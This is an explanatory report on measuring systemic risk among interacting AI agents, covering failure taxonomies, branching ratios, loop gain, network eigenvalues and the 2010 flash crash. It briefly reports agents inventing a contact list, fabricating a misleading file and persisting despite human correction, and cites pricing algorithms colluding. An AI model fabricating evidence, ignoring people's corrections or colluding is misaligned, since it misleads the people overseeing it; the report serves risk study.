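# Measuring systemic risk in deployments of many interacting AI agents

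## What is systemic risk among AI agents, and what should a measure of it do?

Systemic risk is the risk that interactions among the parts of a system stop the whole system from doing its job. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. A bank that fails because of its own bad loans is mainly a problem for its owners and depositors. The risk becomes systemic when that failure causes the banks that lent to it to fail too, or when one shock hits every bank at the same time.

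The same problem now arises with AI agents. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal that a person has set. Most agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text and can write, plan and operate other software. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and trade, and in all these jobs the agents increasingly deal with other agents. A group of agents can fail even if each agent has passed its own tests, so the practical problem is to find quantities that signal trouble in the group while there is still time to act.

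### How agents work together

The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, one agent drafts a contract, a second checks it and a third files it. In a team with a coordinator, one agent plans the work, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. Peers work without a coordinator. They divide a task among themselves through messages, votes or a shared workspace, or work on different tasks in the same place, like several coding agents in one codebase. Competitors in a market act for different owners and interact through prices and bids.

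According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), the most common designs among deployed systems on one development platform have either a coordinator or a router, which sends each request to the right specialist. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the coordinator as a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck for the whole team. Deployments also mix these arrangements. For example, a coordinator may assign work to ten coding agents, which then act as peers whenever two of them change the same function.

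### Why testing each agent is not enough

Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list that had never existed and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Testing one of those later agents on its own would probably have revealed little wrong with its first inference, since data loss is a reasonable guess when a file with that name is empty. But another agent had created the misleading evidence, and a test with fixed inputs can't reproduce that interaction.

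A second gap concerns errors that agents have in common. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, starts from the premise that financial stability depends on distress mostly striking one institution at a time, so that the rest of the system can absorb it. If many agents run on the same underlying model, one fault in that model reaches all of them together, and adding more agents does not dilute it. Checking a single firm's use of the model will not show how many other firms share the exposure. The paper's argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration to data from real deployments the central open problem, and this is true of the whole field.

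Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The first condition needs qualifying, because separate tests can reveal something about a group if someone compares the results. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios and compared their answers. The comparison showed how far the models' behaviour would move together in a market, even though no model traded against another. Ordinary testing loses this information because it scores each model against a pass mark.

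### What counts as instability

A measure of systemic risk has to predict instability, in which a disturbance grows or persists instead of dying out. Healthy systems routinely absorb disturbances. Whether a disturbance dies out depends on the feedback between the agents and the system they make up. Darius and colleagues call this feedback stable when reinforcing and inhibiting signals balance and the system settles. It is unstable when only one kind of signal operates, as in a nuclear chain reaction, where each fission releases neutrons that cause more fissions.

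To test a measure, a researcher needs an outcome concrete enough to put a date on.

- In a market, the price moves away from what the asset is worth and stays away, or its swings widen. Ross and colleagues record the average gap between price and true value, which they call tracking error, along with volatility, the size of the price swings. They know the true value because they set it in their simulation. In a real market nobody does, so an observer has to fall back on volatility and similar signs.
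- In a computing service, a burst of requests arrives and then ends, but the queue goes on growing or requests go on timing out.
- In a software team, agents break the shared version of the code faster than they repair it, so the code spends more and more of the day failing its own tests.

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before instability begins, early enough to act on. How early it must change depends on how long the response takes. An exchange can halt trading within seconds, but a company may need weeks to replace the model behind half of its agents.

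### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification of group failures. It sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the driving rules of different countries. Both copies aimed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, but one learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following Indian convention. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, and the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Either convention works well if everybody follows it, so the failure comes from combining the two, and no test of one driver could find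 it. The experimenters chose conflicting conventions on purpose, so the 77.5% failure rate shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

In this classification, conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap. It is any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Examples include war, lawsuits and overfishing. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which LLM agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

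Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is the German petrol market, where many filling stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. A colluding market can have steady prices and no clashes, so a measure of instability would not detect that sellers are failing to compete. Systemic risk therefore includes more than instability, and detecting collusion requires separate measures.

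Hammond and colleagues distinguish these failure types from seven risk factors that can produce them: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and security weaknesses. The risk factors are more useful for measurement because an observer can rarely see an agent's goals, but can often see which agents send messages to which others and how quickly they react.

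### Four families of measure

Most proposals for measuring a group of agents belong to one of four families. Conflict measures divide the number of clashes over a shared resource or goal by the number of opportunities for a clash. "Conflict" has a looser meaning here than in the classification above, because two coding agents that overwrite each other's work have clashed even if they serve the same owner and want the same thing. Coupling measures estimate how strongly one agent's action or failure changes what other agents do. Cascade depth measures count the steps from a first failure to the last one it leads to. Similarity measures record how closely the agents' actions or errors are correlated, whether or not the agents interact.

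One of these four quantities can be high while another is low. Two trading agents on the same model may be nearly identical but never react to each other until the same false news item reaches both. Agents working in a busy codebase may clash every hour but resolve each clash in a minute, so the conflict rate is high while cascades stay short. There is no reason to assume in advance that the four rise together before a breakdown, or that any of them rises at all.

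### How a measure earns trust

A measure has to be available before the event, and several proposals have trouble meeting this requirement. Bisconti and colleagues suggest "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half of the agents, but have not yet tested it. Nobody can calculate it for a given error until half of the agents have that error. Likewise, the depth of a cascade is known only once the cascade has ended. Operators can still use such measures as leading indicators by calculating them on earlier, smaller incidents, but somebody has to show that small incidents resemble large ones.

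A measure of systemic risk also has to predict better than simple baselines such as load and volatility, which are easy to collect. A computing service under heavy load is more likely to fail than an idle one, and a market that swung widely in the last hour is more likely to swing widely in the next. An elaborate index of coupling that rises only when load rises adds no information beyond load.

The usual score for such comparisons is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for:

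R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A model that always guesses the average has an R² of 0, and a perfect model has an R² of 1. Adding adjustable numbers to a model can raise its R² on the data used to fit it, because some of them will match chance patterns in that data. To guard against this, researchers use out-of-sample testing, in which they fit the model on one part of the data and score it on another. A model that has learned chance patterns can score below 0 on this test.

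Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, show how much this matters. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team arrangement and tried to predict each one's success rate. Predicting success rates poses the same statistical problem as predicting instability. They split the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

| What the model used | R² on the fitted data | R² on held-out data |
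|---|---|---|
| Model capability, number of tools, number of agents | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| The same, plus measures of coordination, single-agent performance and combinations of these | 0.463 | 0.373 |

The extra measures seem to add 0.058 on the fitted data but add only 0.013 on held-out data, which is tiny compared with the variation of about 0.17 between parts of the data. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave every team with the same arrangement the same value for each coordination measure, so those measures could not distinguish smooth-running teams from chaotic ones. The full model did better at the simpler task of identifying the best arrangement, which it did in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. It did poorly when they left out a whole benchmark and used the others to predict its success rates. That last test is the relevant one for crises. Minutes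 from the same crash resemble each other, so a fair test holds out entire crashes rather than a random selection of minutes.

An operator deciding which of ten deployments to inspect first needs a correct ranking, not exact failure rates. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. One version, Kendall's τ (tau), is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. The five arrangements of Kim and colleagues make ten pairs. The rankings of these arrangements on financial analysis and on a planning game agree about three pairs and disagree about seven, so τ is (3 − 7) ÷ 10, or −0.4. Kim and colleagues report a τ of 0.89 for the stability of rankings across task domains, which is hard to reconcile with their own success rates on these two benchmarks.

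The remaining requirement is few false alarms, which is harder to meet than it seems because crises are rare. Suppose that one week in 200 precedes a crisis, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks and 5% of calm ones. Over 20,000 weeks, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 weeks that precede a crisis, but it would also go off in 995 of the 19,900 calm weeks. Only 90 of its 1,085 alarms, or about 8%, would be right. To be right half the time with the same catch rate, it could go off in no more than about 0.45% of calm weeks. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, since an alarm that never goes off is right in 99.5% of weeks.

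Whether 8% is good enough depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, argue that indicators should be judged against the policymaker's decision, including the timing and stability of the signal, though they concede that the costs and benefits of acting are hard to assess. In the example, an alarm raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 0.5% to about 8%, so a response that reliably prevents the crisis is justified if it costs less than about a twelfth of the damage. Asking an engineer to look at the logs probably meets that test, but closing a market probably does not. The frequency of checks also matters, because a computing service that checks its measures every minute with the same 5% false-alarm rate would produce 72 false alarms on a calm day, and its operators would soon stop reading them.

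## How are coupling and cascade depth calculated?

The branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers, connects coupling to cascade depth. An operator who can estimate it from small, frequent incidents can calculate how far cascades will usually spread without waiting for a large one. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, trace the mathematics to Francis Galton, who studied in the nineteenth century why prominent families died out, and to scientists working on nuclear chain reactions at Los Alamos.

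### From links to cascades

Suppose several agents maintain one product, and each passes its code to two others, which build on it. When an agent makes a mistake, each recipient has a 40% chance of building that mistake into its own work. This probability is the coupling between the two agents. In a graph of the team, each agent is a dot and each handover is an arrow marked with its coupling, 0.4. The branching ratio n is the sum of the couplings on the arrows leaving one agent, here 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

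The first mistake therefore triggers 0.8 further mistakes on average. Each of those triggers another 0.8, which makes 0.64 at the second step, 0.512 at the third and n^k at step k. The mean cascade size S is the sum over all steps, including the first mistake:

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying this sum by n gives the same sum without its leading 1, so nS = S − 1. Rearranging gives a formula that holds as long as n is below 1:

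S = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

In the example, one mistake leads to a cascade of 5 mistakes on average, counting the first.

The same reasoning limits depth. Every cascade that reaches step k contributes at least one failure at that step, so the chance of reaching step k is at most n^k, the average number of failures there. The exact chance depends on how many recipients each agent has. For two recipients and a transmission probability p, let q be the chance that a cascade ends before step k. Then the chance that it ends before step k + 1 is (1 − p + pq)², because each recipient must either escape the mistake or start a cascade that ends before its own step k. Starting from q = 0 and repeating the calculation five times gives the last column below.

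| Branching ratio n | Mean cascade size | Upper limit on the chance of reaching depth 5 | Exact chance with two recipients per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% | 34% |

When n is close to 1, a small error in n produces a large error in the mean cascade size. If n is only known to be between 0.92 and 0.98, the mean cascade size could be anywhere from 12.5 to 50.

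The mean is also a poor guide to the size of a typical cascade. With n = 0.8 and two recipients, 36% of mistakes trigger nothing and more than half of all cascades involve at most two agents, but a few large cascades raise the average to five. In the size distribution that Corral and Font-Clos derive, cascades become exponentially rare above a size of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − n)². Raising n from 0.8 to 0.95 increases this threshold sixteenfold, from 25 to 400, but increases the mean only fourfold. At n = 0.95, fewer than one cascade in a hundred exceeds 400 failures, so a log of fifty incidents will probably contain none that large.

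If n is above 1, the sum is infinite and a cascade can grow until it runs out of agents, but many cascades stop early. For example, if each agent has two recipients and a failure has a 60% chance of spreading to each, n is 1.2, yet 44% of first failures lead to a cascade that stops on its own. A few incidents that stopped on their own are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Loop gain

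Agents sometimes react to each other through something they all share, such as a price, so nobody can tell which agent triggered which. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes a well-known case in which falling prices cause investors who trade with borrowed money to reach their borrowing limits. They then have to sell, which lowers prices further and forces more selling.

Loop gain is the fraction of a disturbance that comes back as a new disturbance after one round of reactions. Suppose selling $1 million of an asset lowers its price by 0.1%, and trading agents together sell $6 million for every 1% the price falls. A 1% fall then causes a further fall of 0.6%, so the loop gain is 0.6. The next rounds add 0.36%, 0.216% and so on. This is the same series as before, with loop gain in place of n, so the total fall is 1% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. Loop gain is based on the sizes of successive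 disturbances, rather than the number of events used for the branching ratio.

*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) calculates loop gain for funds that promise a multiple of a stock's daily return, and so must buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Loop gain here is the price impact of their trades multiplied by the capital they have to rebalance. It is between 0.06 and 0.22 for the largest groups of such funds on single US stocks, and it averaged 0.51 for the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix after similar funds launched there in 2026. In the simple formula, a loop gain of 0.22 enlarges a shock by 28%, and a loop gain of 0.51 slightly more than doubles it.

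Nagaraj and Lee apply the series to AI agents that copy one another. If each agent adds half of its peers' average behaviour to its own, the average harm doubles, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. But they also show that copying alone creates no systemic shock. In a large group, the agents' separate errors average out before the loop can amplify them, so harm is higher but steady. Anyone who claims that communication between agents is dangerous therefore needs to specify what it amplifies.

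### When can one failure reach a large part of the network?

The simplest network to analyse is a random graph, in which links connect agents at random. If an agent has c links on average and each link passes on a failure with probability q, the branching ratio n is cq. With ten links per agent, n is 0.8 when q is 8% and 1.2 when q is 12%. A failure affects only a handful of agents when n is below 1, however large the network is, but it can reach a fixed share of the network when n is above 1.

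That share, S, follows from asking how an agent escapes. On average it has n links that would pass on a failure, and each leads to an affected agent with probability S, so about nS links bring the failure to it. In a random graph the chance that no link does is e^(−nS). The affected share is therefore the solution of

S = 1 − e^(−nS)

S is about 31% for n = 1.2 and about 58% for n = 1.5. S is also the chance that a failure in a randomly chosen agent starts a large outbreak. So at n = 1.2, about 31% of first failures spread to about 31% of the agents, and the rest stay small.

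Nagaraj and Lee use this result to compare remedies. Making agents less alike can lower the transmission probability and bring n below 1. Alternatively, an operator can divide the fleet into separate segments. Four equal segments would limit an outbreak at n = 1.2 to about 8% of the fleet, but only if the failure starts in a single segment. An attacker who compromises one agent in each segment can still cause an outbreak that reaches the full 31%.

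### Uneven networks

Real deployments rarely look like random graphs. A coordinator may exchange messages with every other agent, while most workers deal only with the coordinator. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, solved the case in which some members have many more links than others but the connections are otherwise random. If k is an agent's number of links and T is the transmission probability, the branching ratio is

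n = T × (average of k(k − 1)) ÷ (average of k)

Failures spread along links, so they reach an agent with 20 links ten times as often as an agent with 2. A failure that reaches an agent with k links can then spread along the other k − 1. Well-connected agents, or hubs, therefore both receive more failures and pass on more.

Two networks can have the same average number of links per agent, and so the same score on an index of average coupling, but differ in how far failures spread. In the first network, every agent has 4 links. In the second, 90% of the agents have 2 links and 10% have 22, which also averages 4. T is 20% in both. In the first, a failure can spread onward through 3 links, so n is 0.6 and cascades die out after three failures on average. In the second, the formula gives 12 onward links, so n is 2.4 and failures can spread widely.

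Newman's example has a similar gap. In a network with a few highly connected members, large outbreaks became possible at a transmission probability of 0.329, which matched simulations with 100,000 members. A model that gave everybody the same average number of contacts put the threshold at 0.558, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly judged probabilities between the two thresholds to be safe.

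Averaging causes less error when only the transmission probabilities vary. If they differ at random from link to link, replacing them with their mean gives the correct threshold and mean outbreak size, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), although it fails in other respects. Averaging is less reliable when transmission depends on a member's position, and this dependence can also reduce the danger. Newman shows that large outbreaks cannot occur if a member's chance of passing on a failure along each link is inversely proportional to its number of links. A coordinator with 100 links is a serious hazard only if its messages strongly influence many of the recipients.

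### The largest eigenvalue

An operator who knows the actual network can do better than a formula based on link counts. The influence matrix lists, for each pair of agents, how many failures in one agent a failure in the other directly causes on average. Multiplying it by a list of current failures gives the expected failures at the next step. Over many steps, the total grows or shrinks by a typical factor per step, and this factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. It plays the part of n for the network as a whole, and the threshold is again 1. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains the threshold as a sum over all the paths that a failure can take, which is the matrix version of 1 + n + n² + …

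If a coordinator exchanges messages with 25 workers, and each link passes on failures in both directions with probability 0.25, a coordinator failure causes 6.25 workers to fail on average. Those workers then cause 6.25 × 0.25, or about 1.56, new coordinator failures. Failures therefore grow by a factor of about 1.56 over two steps, or 1.25 per step. This per-step factor is the largest eigenvalue, and because it is above 1, failures can keep spreading. A calculation based on the average number of links would imply that failures die out, because the 26 agents have 1.9 links each on average, and 1.9 × 0.25 is only 0.48.

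Average coupling can also make a network with two-way links of equal strength look safer than it is, but never more dangerous. This is because the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix lies between the average and the largest number of links, as *Spectral properties of complex networks* (2018) notes. The same problem occurs in loans between banks. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) constructs sequences of bank networks with the same average exposure relative to capital that become unstable when the largest eigenvalue passes 1.

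The coordinator example assumes that an agent can recover and then fail again. If each agent fails at most once, a cascade that starts at the coordinator ends with the 6.25 workers. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claimed that the network affects the threshold only through its largest eigenvalue in every published model of virus spread, whether or not recovery brings immunity. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) tested this claim and disagreed. For one-time failures, its simulations supported the link-count approach, which predicted a threshold of about 0.31, over the eigenvalue, which predicted values between 0.06 and 0.11. When members could fail repeatedly, the eigenvalue predicted the threshold better, and one hub with k links could keep failures going once the ratio of the transmission rate to the recovery rate exceeded 1/√k.

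Before choosing a formula, an operator has to decide whether an agent can fail more than once. An agent can fail again if it restarts after a crash, or if it accepts a correction and later believes the same false claim, but not if it has spent its whole budget.

The eigenvalue shows whether failures can sustain themselves, but finding how far one error can travel through a pipeline takes a separate calculation. In a strict pipeline, where nothing flows back, the eigenvalue is exactly 0 because no failure can return to an agent it has left. Yet if each handover passes on an error with probability 0.9, the error has a 66% chance of getting from the first of five agents to the last.

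Groups of agents that each look stable alone can also be unstable together. *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015) shows that when events of different types trigger one another, the system is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of branching ratios is below 1. Suppose that two companies each run a fleet in which a failure triggers, on average, 0.6 further failures in the same fleet and 0.5 in the other company's. Each company could measure a ratio of 0.6 in its own fleet and conclude that cascades will stay small, but the largest eigenvalue for the combined system is 1.1, which makes it unstable.

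### Structural and measured coupling

All these formulas need numbers for the links between agents, and those numbers can come from structural or measured coupling. Structural coupling describes which agents can affect each other, and an operator can read it from permissions, message routes and shared files before anything goes wrong. Measured coupling describes the effects that actually occurred. Newman draws the same distinction for diseases, between the people somebody might infect and the contacts that actually occur.

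Structural coupling usually overstates the danger. Fifty agents with write access to the same codebase have 2,450 possible directed links, most of which may never carry a failure. Measured coupling tends to understate the danger, because a link that has been inactive for a month may still carry a failure in a crisis. Structural coupling is more useful for finding the worst case, and measured coupling is more useful for estimating n under ordinary conditions.

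Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, combine them for groups of LLM agents. They use message logs to establish whose output entered whose context, then check whether the recipient came to rely on a false claim. Merely receiving it does not count. Their model has a probability β that a message from an affected agent leads its recipient to adopt the claim in a given round, and a probability δ that an agent drops the claim. A false claim grows at first if

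β × (largest eigenvalue of the message graph) > δ

With the main model, β ranged from 0.37 for a decentralised team to 0.92 for a layered one, and δ ranged from 0 to 0.025. Agents in these experiments hardly ever dropped a false claim, which makes the criterion less useful for comparing layouts, because any layout in which a message can return to its sender has an eigenvalue of at least 1 and exceeds the threshold many times over.

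When engineers have traced each failure to its cause, they can estimate the branching ratio, n, more simply as the share of all failures that were triggered by other failures. If ten complete incidents contain 50 failures, ten came from outside and 40 were triggered by other failures, so n is 40/50, or 0.8.

Often only the times of the failures are known. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, provide an estimate for this case. If outside causes produce failures at a rate μ and each starts a cascade of mean size 1 ÷ (1 − n), the total rate is μ ÷ (1 − n). The cascades also make the failures arrive in clusters, which raises the variance of the counts. This leads to

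n ≈ 1 − √(mean count ÷ variance of the count)

When failures are unrelated, the variance of their counts equals the mean, which gives n = 0. If hourly failure counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 250, n is about 0.8. The time window has to be long enough to contain most of a cascade, or the estimate comes out too low. But very long windows leave too few counts for a reliable variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud developed the method for market data, where the estimate depends heavily on the window's length.

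Measured coupling can also be misleading if an agent behaves differently in different positions in the network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small model, that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent learned only how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post. Agents shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts they followed had done so, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

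Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades closely without running the full simulation when they measured agents' response separately for each number of contacts, but their predictions failed on uneven networks when they used one average response for all agents. In their calculations, the average response caused no error when every agent had seven contacts. As they made the numbers of contacts more unequal while keeping the mean at seven, the average error rose to between 17 and 30 percentage points of the population. In the simulations, using the average response usually overestimated the spread, but for one post on a sparse network it underestimated it by up to 50 points, so no fixed correction factor could fix both errors.

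### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume an unlimited supply of agents. In a team of 20 with n = 0.95, the mean cascade must be smaller than 20, because some failures would strike agents that have already failed. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models claims in groups of LLM agents as a branching process, lists context, communication capacity and task depth as other limits. In small groups, the threshold also becomes a gradual transition. Nagaraj and Lee state their threshold for very large fleets and recommend it only as a rule of thumb for finite ones. Failures that can recur always die out eventually in a finite network, but Castellano and Pastor-Satorras note that above the threshold, the expected time until they do grows exponentially with a power of the network's size.

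A branching ratio below 1 also protects only against isolated failures. In the most uneven network that Baumann and Starnini simulated, a post reached half of the agents only if roughly 6% to 15% of them, depending on the post, had shared it at the start. With fewer initial sharers, the cascade stayed small. An agent that ignores one contact may copy several, so an operator who tests one failure at a time could find a low branching ratio in a system that collapses when 10% of its agents fail together.

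Coupling can rise under stress. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models stop-loss orders, which sell an asset automatically once its price has fallen by a set amount. The loop gain is the price impact of selling multiplied by the volume of orders that a slightly larger fall would trigger. If few orders are set near a 1% fall and many near 4%, the loop gain can be low after a small shock and above 1 after a larger one. In banking networks, each default also alters the matrix of exposures, as *DebtRank* (2015) points out, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue needs recalculating.

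Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument about stress with a version of their model in which agents share no underlying AI model and suffer only separate errors, but copy one another more in bad times. If the share they copy rises from 0.2 to 0.8, average harm rises from 1.25 to 5 times its level without copying. Because all agents copy more at the same time, a larger fleet does not average out the effect. Measuring loop gain only in calm conditions would therefore miss most of the risk.

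Reactions can also weaken as a cascade grows. Stop-loss orders run out, and agents that have already adopted a false claim cannot adopt it again. Xie and colleagues model this by letting the claim spread only to agents that do not yet hold it. A loop gain that starts above 1 then leads to a large but limited loss. Suppose the gain is 1.2 for the first 3% of a price fall and 0.3 after that. The simple formula gives a meaningless −5, but calculating round by round shows that a 1% shock ends in a fall of about 5.3%.

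Failures that share a cause can be mistaken for coupling, and this error is the hardest to notice. Suppose agents never affect one another, but outages at their model provider occur at random and stop 25 of them each time. The variance of the failure count is then 25 times its mean, and Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives n = 0.8, the value for a strongly coupled system. Engineers who trust this estimate might work to separate the agents from one another, but the next outage would still stop 25 of them.

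## Did any measure warn of the 2010 flash crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within minutes, then recovered most of it. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down 998.5 points, at that time the largest one-day point decline in its history (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011, *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*). Automated programs did much of the trading. They followed far simpler rules than today's AI agents, but the market could break down without any one of them malfunctioning.

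The exchange at the centre of the crash kept a detailed record of trades, which gives researchers a rare chance to test measures of systemic risk. They have tried two, one based on one-sided trading and the other on the branching ratio. Both were elevated shortly before the crash, but nobody has shown that either would have given a usable warning.

### The crash minute by minute

The flash crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect a portfolio against a fall, and it trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the standard account in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

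On the day of the crash, investors were already worried about Greek government debt, prices were swinging widely and traders were placing fewer orders to buy. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this filled the order. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

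At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-mini contracts while selling the underlying shares, or funds that track the same index, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

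By then the high-frequency traders had stopped absorbing the selling. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume looked healthy, although hardly anyone was adding to their holdings. The fund's program set its selling speed by volume alone, so heavy trading made it sell faster, which produced more trading.

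At 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The share market took longer to recover than the E-mini. Falling prices had triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, and there were now very few buyers for them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most shares had recovered too. Anyone who monitored only the E-mini would have seen a recovery while some of the worst trades were still happening in shares and funds.

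The safeguard calculated a kind of cascade size on the day of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard stops a chain of stop-loss orders from executing if the chain would move the price by more than 6 index points, which was then about half a percent. The exchange could make this check because the orders were already in its system. The check worked, but it gave no advance warning because it triggered at the very bottom of the fall.

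### Was one large order to blame?

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the fund. The order made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of the volume while it was executing. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It did more than half of its selling while the price was rising, which fits the regulators' figure of 35,000 contracts sold on the way down. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but nothing in the regulators' account contradicts these numbers. If these numbers are right, the program must have fallen well behind its 9% target during the worst minutes, so the loop between volume and selling was probably weaker in practice than in design.

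The order's effect is better judged against the number of contracts that short-term traders were willing to hold than as a share of volume, because so much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that this number never exceeded 6,000 in total on that day or the three days before. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, more than five times what short-term traders would hold and close to what the fund alone had sold.

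In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large sell orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. CME Group had maintained that the futures market did not cause the crash, but it now said it would review any new information, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. Records of completed trades don't include cancelled orders, so a measure that uses only those records can detect spoofing only through its effect on other traders.

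Kirilenko and colleagues also asked whether short-term traders behaved differently during the crash. They had the exchange's record of every completed E-mini trade on 6 May and the three previous days, including account numbers, and they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern. They classified sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders, which did 34% of the trading on the earlier days, and about 190 slower accounts as market makers, which profit by standing ready to both buy and sell. For every second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before.

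This relationship changed significantly for the market makers as prices fell, but not for the high-frequency traders. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a small change, but there was no sign of a large one. Even the high-frequency traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts just before the pause fitted their usual habit of reducing their holdings quickly.

On the three calmer days, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped to a new level. The pattern was similar on 6 May. Taking the last buy orders at a price does little harm if thousands more are waiting just below, but it moves the price much further when few are waiting.

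Loop gain can rise even when the traders' response to a price change stays constant, because the price impact of each sale can rise. If price impact is inversely proportional to the number of waiting buy orders, loop gain is multiplied by 100 when that number falls to 1% of its morning level. A monitor that checks for unusual behaviour in the most active agents would miss this change.

### VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading

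Easley and colleagues proposed the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN) as a warning. It measures persistently one-sided trading, which they call "toxic". Such trading suggests that one side is better informed. A market maker who buys from a well-informed seller will probably lose money, because the price is about to fall, so market makers may respond to one-sided trading by withdrawing.

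The original calculation has four steps, which Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, set out in detail:

1. Divide all trading into "buckets" of 40,000 contracts, about one fiftieth of an average day's volume. A bucket fills quickly when trading is heavy and slowly when it is light.
2. Within each bucket, group the trades by minute. If the price rose over a minute, count all of that minute's volume as buying, and if it fell, count it all as selling. If the price did not change, use the label of the previous minute.
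3. Calculate the bucket's imbalance, which is the difference between buying and selling volume divided by total volume. A bucket with 30,000 contracts of buying and 10,000 of selling has an imbalance of 0.5.
4. Average the imbalances of the last 50 buckets.

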